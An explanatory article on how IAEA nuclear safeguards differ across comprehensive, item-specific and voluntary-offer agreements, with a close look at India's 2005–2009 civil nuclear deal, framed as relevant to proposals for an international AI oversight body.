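# Unequal nuclear safeguards: how the IAEA covers India, Pakistan, Israel and the nuclear-weapon states, and what that suggests for AI

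## Safeguards, state consent and the three kinds of agreement

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation. Under its founding treaty, the Statute, which took effect in July 1957, it promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not turn peaceful nuclear material and plants to military ends. The Agency calls these checks safeguards, and they now reach almost every country, though on very different terms. Japan and Brazil must account to the Agency for all the nuclear material in their civilian industries. India, Pakistan and Israel account only for the items on a list. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China have no treaty duty to accept inspectors, but each has offered the Agency civilian sites, and the Agency inspects a few of them. Some people who want an international body to police advanced AI take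 the IAEA as their model, so these differences matter outside nuclear policy too.

### What inspectors check

Safeguards focus on nuclear material because it is the hardest part of a bomb to get. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for weapons. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched. Plutonium, also used in bombs, hardly exists in nature, but it forms in any reactor that runs on uranium, and a reprocessing plant can separate it chemically from the spent fuel. A country with a civilian nuclear industry may therefore already own much of what a weapons programme needs.

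The IAEA measures the danger in significant quantities, the approximate amounts of nuclear material at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. One significant quantity is, for example, 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal takes up less than half a litre, so inspectors have to notice a small loss before anyone could turn the missing material into a weapon.

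Safeguards work resembles an audit. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, describes the steps for a state under the most extensive kind of agreement. The state first reports the type and quantity of its nuclear material. The Agency then collects other information to test that report, chooses measures for the country, carries them out, follows up any inconsistencies, and issues a safeguards conclusion at the end of the cycle. On site, inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports and with the material itself, which they count, weigh and sample. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras. A broken seal on a cask shows that someone has opened it, and a camera above a storage pond records any fuel that moves.

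In 2025 the Agency made nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The Egyptian news site El Balad, in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, puts the number of facilities and other locations at more than 1,400. That averages about two visits a year to each, but the visits are not spread evenly. Under the model text for the most extensive agreements, the Agency is meant to concentrate on the stages at which a state holds or makes material that could readily be used in a weapon, and to do as little as possible elsewhere. Enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of plutonium separated from spent fuel, so get far more attention than a university laboratory.

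### Safeguards begin with a request

Nothing in the Statute lets the IAEA send inspectors into a country on its own initiative. Article III.A.5, as reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), provides three routes to safeguards. The Agency may apply them to material, equipment or services it has supplied or arranged, to a deal between states when the parties ask, and "at the request of a State, to any of that State's activities" in atomic energy. Each route starts with a government that wants something, whether nuclear supplies or a way to show its good conduct.

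The drafters of 1956 designed the system this way because they expected the Agency to broker nuclear goods and even hold them. Article IX provides for members to place fissionable material at the Agency's disposal, and for the Agency to store and guard what it holds. A government that wanted a reactor would apply to the Agency, and the Board of Governors would approve the project. As a condition of help, the government would sign a project agreement that promised no military use and included safeguards to check that promise. Article II accordingly requires the Agency to keep its assistance out of military use only "so far as it is able", and it imposes no duty to investigate nuclear work the Agency has had no part in.

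Once a state has accepted safeguards, the Agency has strong powers on paper. Under Article XII, inspectors are to have "access at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves the safeguarded items. The state may send an escort, who may not delay them. But these powers apply only to Agency projects and to arrangements in which the parties have requested safeguards, and only "to the extent relevant to the project or arrangement". The Agency must also consult the state before it designates the inspectors, and Article III.D requires it to respect the sovereign rights of states, subject to the Statute and to the agreements they have signed.

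The Board's safeguards rules from the 1960s, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), are more direct on this point. They bind a state only when a safeguards agreement enters into force, and only "to the extent that they are incorporated therein", so a state that has signed no such agreement cannot breach them.

Article XII.C sets out what happens when a state breaks an agreement. Inspectors report to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to put matters right and reports the breach to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off assistance, ask for the return of supplied goods, and recommend that the state lose its privileges of membership. Most of these penalties hurt only a state that was receiving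 something from the Agency or its members. Governments worry more about the report to the Security Council, which the Board seldom makes. In September 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed to report Iran, although the first three have no treaty obligation to accept safeguards themselves. Reuters' *What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) noted that this would have been the first such report on Iran in twenty years.

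### The treaty that divides states in two

That exemption comes from a different treaty, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The NPT made safeguards, which states could previously request, mandatory for most states. Liou's *Legally bound*, an article in the IAEA's own magazine, counts 191 parties: 186 non-nuclear-weapon states and five nuclear-weapon states.

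Article IX.3 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. China, which first tested in 1964, was the last to qualify. Because the cutoff date is fixed, no other country can become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty by building a bomb. India first exploded a device in 1974, so it could join today only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its arsenal. The same is true of Pakistan and of Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

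Article III.1 requires only the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. Each must conclude an agreement with the IAEA that covers all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, on its territory or under its control anywhere. The safeguards are meant to verify that the state diverts none of this material to nuclear explosives. Exempting the five nuclear-weapon states is consistent within the treaty's terms, since they may lawfully have such explosives and there is no such diversion to detect. In return, the five promise chiefly not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate towards disarmament, but the treaty provides no inspectors to verify those promises.

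The treaty affects countries that never signed it through its export rules. Under Article III.2, every party, including the nuclear-weapon states, agrees not to supply nuclear material, or equipment designed to process, use or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material concerned is under safeguards. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, but they count as non-nuclear-weapon states because they fail the treaty's date test, so such supplies to them must be under safeguards. For a long time, exporters took this to require safeguards only on the goods they supplied, not on the rest of the buyer's nuclear programme.

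### Three agreements compared

The result is three kinds of safeguards agreement. The table shows what each contains, based mainly on the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* and *More on Safeguards agreements*. The numbers are for 2025.

| | Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Item-specific agreement | Voluntary offer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has it | 182 states, almost all of them non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT | 3 states: India, Pakistan, Israel | 5 states: United States, Russia, United Kingdom, France, China |
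| What it covers | All nuclear material in all peaceful activities | Only the facilities, material and equipment that the agreement specifies | Nuclear material in selected facilities |
| Who chooses the sites | Nobody: all such material counts, and the IAEA plans its inspections accordingly | The state, often together with its supplier, through the list | The state offers facilities and the IAEA selects among them |
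| What the state promises | Not to divert the material to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives | Not to use the listed items for nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosives or any military purpose | Not to withdraw material from safeguards except as the agreement provides |
| Whether it can end the agreement | Not while it remains in the NPT, which it can leave on three months' notice | Depends on the agreement; safeguards can lapse when the agreement expires | It can take material out of safeguards on the terms that the agreement sets |

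Published counts differ by one state. El Balad, reporting the Agency's statement for 2025, gives a total of 190 and names only India and Pakistan as the item-specific group. The groups add up to 190 only if Israel is included, and the IAEA named all three a year earlier. Xinhua gives 191, which is also the number of states with agreements in force at the end of June 2025 in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The extra state is most likely North Korea, where the IAEA is not carrying out inspections. At the end of 2025, three NPT members still lacked the comprehensive agreement that Article III requires. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), a speech to the Board. That leaves one state, probably Equatorial Guinea.

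Even comprehensive agreements have gaps. Their 1971 model text, INFCIRC/153, bars nuclear explosives but not other military uses, so a non-nuclear-weapon state may remove material from ordinary safeguards to fuel a submarine, under an arrangement with the IAEA. No state had done so when Australia began negotiating an arrangement for its planned fleet. The Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, confirms in *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) that those consultations continue. Item-specific agreements are stricter on this point because they forbid any military use of the listed items. About a hundred states with little or no nuclear material also have a small quantities protocol, which suspends part of their comprehensive agreement. The original version suspended so much, including the initial report and the IAEA's right to verify, that the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion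 for the states that keep it, of which there were eleven at the end of 2025.

A larger gap came to light in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq was an NPT member with a comprehensive agreement, but inspectors had checked only the sites and material it declared while it pursued a weapons programme elsewhere. The Board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which a state may add to its existing agreement. The state must then report much more, including fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, its uranium mines and its trade in sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice, and they can look for traces of undeclared work by taking environmental samples at places the state never declared.

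The Additional Protocol was meant to strengthen safeguards, but it kept the inequality. A state with a comprehensive agreement that chooses to adopt the protocol must accept the whole model text. The five nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan and Israel may accept only those measures "that they are prepared to accept", in the IAEA's words. By mid-2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states, of which 138 had comprehensive agreements. The other six were the five nuclear-weapon states and India, each with a text of its own choosing. Pakistan and Israel have no protocol. For states in good standing with both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol, the IAEA now estimates how long each technical route to a bomb would take and directs its inspections at the quickest. In 2025 it said that it would consider only later whether to use this refined method in the other eight states.

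The IAEA's Statute proclaims the sovereign equality of its members, but the agency applies one safeguards standard to 182 states and two others to eight. Those eight include every state with a nuclear arsenal except North Korea. Nobody designed this arrangement as a whole. Before the NPT, all safeguards applied only to particular items. The treaty replaced them with more demanding safeguards for states that joined without nuclear weapons. The agency kept the older standard for India, Pakistan and Israel, and added a third for the five nuclear-weapon states.

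## How item-specific safeguards work

For India, Pakistan and Israel, the Agency kept an older standard, a 1968 rulebook called INFCIRC/66/Rev.2 after its number in the Agency's series of information circulars. It is a set of provisions rather than a model agreement, and negotiators choose the clauses that suit a particular reactor or fuel shipment. Buechler, a former director in the Agency's safeguards department, complained in *The future of safeguards under INFCIRC/66/Rev.2* in 1988 that even agreements for similar circumstances often differ in what they cover.

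### A rulebook that grew plant by plant

In January 1961 the Board approved safeguards for reactors that produce less than 100 megawatts of heat, about a thirtieth of the output of a large power reactor, for the nuclear material that goes with them, and for small research facilities. The Board extended the rules to bigger reactors in 1964. In February of that year it also appointed a working group to review the whole system, according to the IAEA's *Revision of the Agency's Safeguards System*, and the revised rules took effect in September 1965. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968) records that reprocessing plants were added in 1966, and plants that convert uranium into a usable chemical form and make it into fuel were added in 1968. The 1968 text leaves procedures for other kinds of plant to be added later, "as necessary". It has none for enrichment plants, although its definition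 of a principal nuclear facility includes them.

The IAEA's improved rules do not apply to agreements already in force unless all the states that signed them ask for the new terms. Israel, the United States and the Agency signed an agreement in June 1965, and it took effect a year later, when the revised rules were already in use. *The Texts of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (IAEA, 1966) shows that the agreement still followed the 1961 rules. The agreement is a good guide to the rest of the system because it gives a number for nearly every step.

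### What goes on the list

Under the rulebook, as under the Statute, safeguards can come about through an Agency project, a deal between states, or a state's own request. In practice, most apply because suppliers required them. Even the items a state submits on its own have usually come from abroad, according to the IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989), a study for the Agency's General Conference. A state can submit a reactor that it designed and built alone, but the rulebook doesn't require it to.

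The agreement with Israel was a supplier agreement. The United States had cooperated with Israel on civil nuclear work since 1955 and had the right to check that Israel used American goods peacefully. It handed these checks to the Agency and suspended its own right to make them for as long as the goods stayed on the Agency's list.

Agreements call this list the inventory. Israel and the United States drew up the initial inventory together, and the agreement took effect on the day the Agency accepted it. After that, the Agency relied on the two governments to report new transfers. They had to report each one jointly, normally within two weeks of its arrival, and the Agency then had 30 days to add the items or tell the governments that it could not safeguard them.

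An inventory under the 1968 rules has three parts. The main part lists the supplied or submitted items and the nuclear material that the state has made from them. The subsidiary part lists any other plant while it stores, uses or processes something from the main part. For example, it lists a home-built reactor from the time foreign fuel arrives until the last of that fuel leaves. The inactive part lists material that the Agency has exempted from safeguards or for which it has suspended them.

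Safeguards also spread beyond the original items. If a plant is on the main part of the inventory, they cover all the nuclear material that the plant produces, processes or uses, wherever it came from, so domestic uranium comes under safeguards when it goes into an imported reactor. If nuclear material is on the main part, safeguards cover the special fissionable material (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) that forms in it or through its use. The same rule applies to each later generation, so if a state extracts plutonium from imported fuel, makes new fuel with it and burns that in another reactor, the plutonium that forms there also comes under safeguards. Israel had to include such material in its routine reports, but the agreement treated it as listed from the moment it formed. If the parties disagreed about the amount, the Agency's calculation stood until they agreed.

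These lists also include items that are not nuclear material, such as equipment, heavy water (which lets a reactor run on natural uranium) and, in some agreements, technical information. Buechler explains that in a state with unsafeguarded plants, imported equipment could help to make plutonium that no inspector sees. Once all of a state's nuclear material is under safeguards, the Agency no longer needs to track the equipment, because any nuclear material made with it is already covered.

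How often inspectors may visit a plant depends on how much nuclear material it handles, measured in effective kilograms. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne at 3 per cent comes to 0.9 effective kilograms. A tonne of natural uranium comes to 0.1. For a reactor, the figure used is the largest of its stock, its yearly throughput and the special fissionable material it could make in a year. A reactor at or below 1 effective kilogram gets no routine inspections. The maximum number of routine inspections then rises in steps to twelve a year, and above 60 effective kilograms inspectors have a right of access at all times.

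### How material comes off the list

Small amounts of nuclear material can stay outside safeguards. Under the 1966 agreement, the Agency had to safeguard plutonium or fully enriched uranium only above 200 grams, and natural uranium only above 10 tonnes. Israel could also name small reactors for exemption, each under 3 megawatts and no more than 6 megawatts in total. The 5-megawatt research reactor that the Agency safeguards in Israel is too big to qualify. Under the 1968 rulebook, a state can ask for an exemption for up to 1 kilogram of plutonium, an eighth of a significant quantity.

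| | Israel–United States–IAEA agreement, 1966 | Rulebook of 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt plutonium or fully enriched uranium | 200 g | 1 kg |
| Exempt natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Exempt depleted uranium (under 0.5 per cent uranium-235) | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Exempt reactors | Under 3 MW thermal each, 6 MW in total | Under 3 MW thermal each, 6 MW in total |
| Plutonium on which safeguards can be suspended without a substitute | 1 kg | 1 kg |

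Suspension temporarily lifts safeguards on listed material so that a state can send it to a plant outside safeguards, such as for reprocessing or testing. Israel could do this within its own territory with up to 1 kilogram of plutonium at a time. To send more, it had to list a substitute of at least the same amount and the same type of material, not already under safeguards. When the original came back, it replaced the substitute on the list.

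The 1968 rulebook also lets a state that is reprocessing spent fuel take the plutonium out of safeguards for up to six months, if the Agency agrees. In exchange, the state must place under safeguards uranium enriched to at least 90 per cent, containing as much uranium-235 by weight as the plutonium it removes. For 8 kg of plutonium, that would take at most 8.9 kg of such uranium. The exchange is unequal by the Agency's present measure, since 8 kg of plutonium is one significant quantity and 8 kg of uranium-235 is about a third of one.

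Substitution can also be permanent. A state may take material off the safeguards list if it adds an equal weight of fissionable isotopes in the same element, at a similar or higher concentration. The Agency must agree, and it may accept plutonium in place of the uranium-235 in fuel enriched to 5 per cent or less. Afterwards, inspectors safeguard as much fissionable material as before, but possibly none of what the foreign supplier sold. The rules protect a quantity rather than particular shipments, which makes sense for a system based on accounting. A state with unsafeguarded stocks of its own can therefore choose which batch to keep under safeguards.

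Safeguards on material can end permanently in several other ways. The state may return the material to the supplier, send it to another country where safeguards will apply, consume it, or dilute it until nobody could use or recover it. Domestic uranium that came under safeguards only because it went through a listed reactor can leave safeguards once the state has removed it and separated out the plutonium, which stays on the list. Safeguards also end when the conditions in the agreement "no longer apply, by expiration of the agreement or otherwise".

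### What happens when the agreement expires

The system had a large gap because agreements could expire. The 1966 agreement was to last until 4 April 1975, and any party could end it earlier on six months' notice. Israel's promise not to put the items to military use held only "during the term of this Agreement". Without a replacement, the Agency's safeguards on the reactor and its fuel would have lapsed, and the United States would have had to fall back on the rights it had suspended. A new agreement took effect on the day the old one ran out.

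In August 1973 the Director General asked the Board to close the gap in future agreements. The memorandum, GOV/1621, was restricted, but the Indian journalist Varadarajan posted its text online from a 1985 book, in *Gov/1621* (2008). It recommended that an agreement's duration depend on how long the state uses the supplied items, and that rights and obligations continue for supplied nuclear material, and for anything the state makes with supplied items, until the Agency ends safeguards on them under the rulebook. According to an annex, when an agreement expires or a party ends it, no new items enter the inventory, and everything already there stays until it qualifies for removal. Equipment qualifies if it goes back to the supplier, moves to another country under safeguards, or is no longer usable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards. The Board accepted both recommendations, according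 to the 1989 IAEA study.

The guidance concerned goods "supplied to States by third parties" and left unclear how to treat plants that a state had built itself. The 1968 rulebook lists grounds for ending safeguards on material but none for ending them on a plant. *Termination of safeguards on indigenous reactors* (Varadarajan, 2008) explains that the rulebook's drafters assumed plants would come from abroad and that the supply agreement would settle when safeguards ended. GOV/1621 suggests that the grounds for removing equipment and plants from safeguards "could be based on" those for material. Varadarajan, writing as India prepared to submit reactors of its own design, took this to include the ground of expired conditions, so that a state could withdraw a home-built reactor if the conditions on which it had submitted it no longer held.

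That reading is possible, but the annex gives it little support. The annex was meant to prevent items from being released from safeguards just because an agreement had expired, and the additional conditions it suggests for releasing equipment are physical: the item is used up, unusable or beyond recovery. The doubt remains because the 1973 guidance was not written with home-built reactors in mind. How long safeguards on such a reactor last depends on the wording of the individual agreement.

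### One reactor with two sources of fuel

An example shows what these rules leave out. Suppose a state has built its own reactor and has not submitted it to the Agency. Assume, in round numbers, that the reactor burns 100 tonnes of natural uranium a year in a single load and that each tonne of spent fuel contains 3 kg of plutonium, so it produces 300 kg of plutonium a year. Twenty tonnes of the fuel come from abroad under safeguards, and eighty come from domestic mines. The state asks for no exemptions.

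When the foreign fuel arrives, the Agency lists the 20 tonnes in the main part of its inventory. It reviews the reactor's design before the fuel goes in and lists the reactor in the subsidiary part. Because the reactor can make far more than 60 effective kilograms of plutonium a year, inspectors have access at all times while the foreign fuel is there. The 80 tonnes of domestic uranium stay off the inventory.

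When foreign and domestic fuel share a reactor, neutrons from each turn uranium in the other into plutonium. Nobody can tell which supplier's fuel is responsible for a given plutonium atom, so the rulebook uses a ratio. Let *r* be the fissionable isotopes in the safeguarded fuel divided by all the fissionable isotopes in the reactor. If *r* is below 0.3, the Agency safeguards that fraction of the plutonium. If *r* is 0.3 or more, it safeguards all of it.

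Here the safeguarded fuel contains about 140 kg of uranium-235 out of 700 kg, so *r* is 0.2. The Agency safeguards 60 kg of plutonium, or seven and a half significant quantities. The state can use the other 240 kg, or thirty significant quantities, as it likes.

| Reactor and fuel | *r* | Plutonium under safeguards | Plutonium outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-built, 20 tonnes of foreign fuel | 0.20 | 60 kg | 240 kg |
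| Home-built, 29 tonnes of foreign fuel | 0.29 | 87 kg | 213 kg |
| Home-built, 30 tonnes of foreign fuel | 0.30 | 300 kg | none |
| Supplied or submitted reactor, any fuel | does not matter | 300 kg | none |
| Home-built neighbour, domestic fuel only | 0 | none | 300 kg |

Increasing the foreign fuel from 29 to 30 tonnes takes the ratio to 0.3 and brings another 213 kg of plutonium under safeguards, so a state that wants to keep plutonium outside safeguards has a strong reason to stay just below that threshold. The ratio is calculated from the mass of fissile isotopes, not the total mass of fuel, so enriched fuel raises it more per tonne. Ten tonnes of foreign fuel at 3 per cent contain 300 kg of uranium-235, against 630 kg in 90 tonnes of natural uranium. This gives a ratio of 0.32, which puts all the plutonium under safeguards although nine-tenths of the fuel is domestic.

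The state next sends the spent fuel from the original load, with its 20 tonnes of foreign uranium, to a reprocessing plant that is not itself on the list. At first the Agency watches only the area where the fuel waits. Once fuel moves into the rest of the plant, the operator should measure and sample the safeguarded part separately if possible. Otherwise, safeguards cover everything in that campaign, the run between two cleanings of the equipment. Afterwards the state and the Agency agree which 60 kg of the output, less processing losses, remains under safeguards. The plant then comes off the list. The state may still exchange the 60 kg for plutonium from elsewhere, provided the substitute matches it in fissionable content and quality.

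The neighbouring reactor in the table has the same design but runs wholly on domestic uranium. It makes 300 kg of plutonium a year, more than 37 significant quantities, and the Agency receives no reports about it and sends no inspectors. If the state is short of uranium, the 20 tonnes it imports for the other reactor free 20 tonnes of its own for this one, where they would yield 60 kg of plutonium. The shipment would then add as much plutonium outside safeguards as under them.

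### The two promises compared

Under item-specific agreements, states promise not to use the listed items for any military purpose. States could at first argue that this promise allowed explosions for supposedly civil purposes, and India called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion. In February 1975, according to the IAEA's 1989 study, the Director General told the Board that the promise covered the development, manufacture and testing of nuclear explosives of any kind. Many later agreements explicitly mention nuclear explosives.

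Comprehensive safeguards cover more but make an exception for submarine fuel, and the model text gives the Agency little control over that exception. According to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), which reprints the text, the arrangement with the Agency covers timing, reporting and similar procedures, and does not involve approving the military activity or having classified knowledge of it. A state with an item-specific list has no such exception for listed fuel, but it may use anything not on the list to fuel submarines or make bombs.

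Item-specific agreements are stricter in two other respects. They cover equipment and heavy water, whereas comprehensive safeguards apply to nuclear material. Agreements that follow the 1973 guidance also last longer, because items stay under safeguards until the state has used them up, even if the agreement has ended. A comprehensive agreement has to remain in force only while the state belongs to the NPT. It usually suspends the state's older item-specific agreements "while the Agreement is in force". Under that wording, any that had not expired would apply again if the state left the treaty.

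Under a comprehensive agreement, however, the Agency keeps a single inventory for the whole country, while under item-specific agreements it can account only for what is on the lists. In the example, 60 kg of plutonium is under a strict ban on military use, but the 540 kg in the two reactors is under no ban. For finding out whether a state is making bombs, coverage matters much more than how strict the ban is.

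In 1976, at the Board's request, the Secretariat drafted a model agreement for states outside the NPT. It banned any military use, applied safeguards to all nuclear material and plants, and provided for safeguards to continue after the agreement ended. Albania accepted an agreement on these lines, which the Board approved in 1988. When the Agency described it the following year, no other country had asked for one.

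### From ten states to three

Buechler recalls that when the NPT took effect in 1970, its safeguards were generally expected to replace the older kind soon. By the end of 1986 they largely had. The Agency then had 41 agreements of the older kind, under INFCIRC/66/Rev.2, with ten member states and Taiwan. These covered 72 of the 485 safeguarded facilities in non-nuclear-weapon states. Five of the ten states (Argentina, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa) were running or building reprocessing or enrichment plants outside safeguards.

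Buechler was more worried about the quality of the work than its volume. The rules dated from the 1960s and offered little guidance on cameras, seals or modern material accounting. Agreements also overlapped, with 29 of the 72 facilities subject to more than one and some to four. Uranium from one country might go through a fuel plant from a second and into a reactor from a third, and so fall under three agreements with different terms. The unsafeguarded plants also made the safeguarded ones more expensive to inspect, because the Agency had to allow for the chance that material diverted from a safeguarded reactor would go to an unsafeguarded reprocessing plant nearby.

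He thought a state that would not join the NPT could still replace its separate agreements with a single one, or promise on its own to put all its present and future nuclear activities under safeguards. He conceded that such a political promise would be less binding than a treaty, though it might come close if the state made it formal enough. Most of the states concerned eventually went further and joined the NPT: Spain in 1987, South Africa in 1991, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. In each, a comprehensive agreement replaced the older ones.

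South Africa secretly built a small nuclear arsenal, then dismantled it before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel were not willing to do the same. No rule required them to, and their existing safeguards agreements did not depend on membership of any treaty. Safeguards in these three countries have therefore expanded only where a supplier asked for them or the government saw some benefit in offering more.

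## India: civilian reactors under safeguards, military ones outside

India saw such a benefit in 2005. Most of its power reactors run on natural uranium and heavy water, so it can fuel them without enrichment plants, but its mines could not supply them all, and other countries had almost stopped selling it uranium. Safeguards covered only the foreign-built plants: two American reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, two of Canadian design in Rajasthan, and two Russian ones still under construction at Kudankulam in the far south. Indian engineers had adapted the Canadian design for the rest, and the Agency had no right to inspect those.

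### The export rule that shut India out

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting governments agree conditions for nuclear trade, was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear explosion. The device contained plutonium from Cirus, a research reactor near Mumbai that Canada had supplied on a promise of peaceful use. The main exporters began meeting in 1975. Members adopt the group's guidelines by consensus rather than by treaty, and each government applies them when it grants export licences.

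At first the guidelines required safeguards only on the goods sold, and exporters read the NPT the same way. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's hidden programme, the Group tightened the rule. Under paragraph 4(a) of its guidelines, a member may sell reactors, fuel and other specialised nuclear items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if that state has put all the nuclear material in its present and future peaceful activities under safeguards. Most NPT members already had to accept comprehensive safeguards, so the change added no obligation for them, but it shut India, Pakistan and Israel out of this market.

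India relied on two exceptions to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's full-scope safeguards rule. Paragraph 4(b) allows sales needed to run an existing safeguarded plant safely, and paragraph 4(c) exempts contracts made before the rule. Russia applied the second exception to the Kudankulam plant because the project rested on a 1988 deal. Fuel for the Tarapur plant was less secure. According to *Nuclear Power in India*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, Russia deferred to the Group in late 2004 and refused to send more fuel, then agreed in March 2006 to resume supply under the safety exception.

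### What India offered, and what it got

In a joint statement with the United States in July 2005, India said it was willing to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, declare the civilian plants to the IAEA and place them under safeguards. The United States undertook to change its own law and to persuade other nuclear suppliers to allow civilian nuclear trade with India. Under its 2006 separation plan, India would list for safeguards 14 of the 22 power reactors it was running or building, in stages by 2014, and keep the other eight outside.

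Six of the 14 were the foreign-built reactors, which were under safeguards or due to come under them anyway. The offer added eight Indian-built heavy-water reactors of about 220 megawatts of electricity (MWe) each: four in Rajasthan, two at Kakrapar in Gujarat and two at Narora, near Delhi. India alone decided which reactors counted as civilian.

Several approvals still had to follow. According to a US fact sheet reproduced in *U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative*, on the New Zealand news site Scoop, Congress passed the Hyde Act, a legal framework for trade with India, in December 2006, and the two governments finished negotiating their cooperation agreement in July 2007. The IAEA's Board approved a safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008. The Nuclear Suppliers Group met later that month but reached no decision, after talks that New Zealand's disarmament minister called "robust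 and constructive" in Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008). According to the group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008), it met again on 4 September and adopted a revised text by consensus two days later. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that opposed the decision, said that six governments had spoken against the deal and that the United States had pressed them to give way. In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), India's prime minister welcomed the end of a "technology denial regime".

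The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) sets aside paragraphs 4(a), 4(b) and 4(c) of the Group's guidelines for India, so that members may sell it nuclear goods for use in civilian plants under IAEA safeguards. For this one country, the Group went back to its practice before 1992, when it asked for safeguards only on the goods and the places that used them. The other guidelines still apply, including those that restrict sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

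In exchange, the Group noted steps that India had "voluntarily taken", including the separation plan, the safeguards agreement, a promise to adopt an Additional Protocol, stricter export controls and a continued moratorium on nuclear tests. None of these steps limits how much plutonium or highly enriched uranium India makes for weapons. If India tested a bomb, any member could call for consultations, but nothing in the waiver would end trade automatically.

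### An agreement that began with an empty list

The safeguards agreement follows the item-specific rules of INFCIRC/66. The Secretariat explained in a cover note to the Board (IAEA 2008) that it had drafted an "umbrella agreement" at India's request, so that India could add plants one by one without a new agreement for each. It expected safeguarding the first new plant to cost the Agency about €1.2 million in the first year.

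When the agreement entered into force on 11 May 2009, its annex, which lists the plants under safeguards, was empty. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) lets India add a plant by letter, "on the basis of its sole determination", and safeguards start on the day the Agency receives the letter. The Agency has no way to request a plant that India leaves out. The August 2020 annex, in the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2020), gives the date of each addition.

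| Year | What India added | Power reactors on the list | All facilities on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Six fuel plants at Hyderabad, six foreign-built reactors, Rajasthan 5 and 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 2010 | Rajasthan 3 and 4, Kakrapar 1 and 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 2012 | A store for spent fuel at Tarapur | 12 | 19 |
| 2014 | A store for nuclear material at Tarapur, Narora 1 and 2 | 14 | 22 |
| 2017 | Kakrapar 3 and 4 | 16 | 24 |
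| 2018 | Kudankulam 3 and 4 | 18 | 26 |
| 2019 | Rajasthan 7 and 8 | 20 | 28 |
| 2020 | A fuel plant at Kota, Rajasthan | 20 | 29 |

India met its target with the Narora reactors in December 2014 and has since gone beyond it. Eight of the 20 reactors are foreign-built, and their suppliers would have insisted on safeguards anyway. The other 12 are Indian-built, and without the deal India could have kept all of them outside. India had a practical reason to list the most recent four, which produce 700 MWe each. Up to 40 per cent of their fuel is slightly enriched uranium, which India planned to import at first, according to the World Nuclear Association. The IAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, an index of the agreement's documents, shows one more addition to the list in January 2023.

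Some sites are split between the civilian and military sides. At Tarapur, reactors 1 and 2 are on the list of safeguarded facilities, but the larger reactors 3 and 4 next door are not. Several entries for the Nuclear Fuel Complex in Hyderabad cover only "Block A" of a plant.

The agreement also limits what the Agency may do. The agreement's stated purpose is to guard against the withdrawal of safeguarded material from civilian use. Paragraph 5 requires the Agency not to hinder any work that India does for its own purposes with material or technology it acquired independently of the agreement, a description that fits the weapons programme. If a question arises about India's conduct, paragraph 106 bars the Agency from drawing conclusions until India has had a chance to explain.

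### "Corrective measures" and the way out

India did not want to put its reactors under permanent inspection and then have suppliers cut off their fuel. The preamble to its safeguards agreement therefore describes reliable access to foreign fuel, and support for a fuel reserve to last the lifetime of India's reactors, as an "essential basis" of its consent. It adds that India "may take corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign supplies fail. The agreement does not define these measures. The closest operative provision is paragraph 52, which requires India to report when a breach of a supply arrangement disrupts a plant listed under the agreement.

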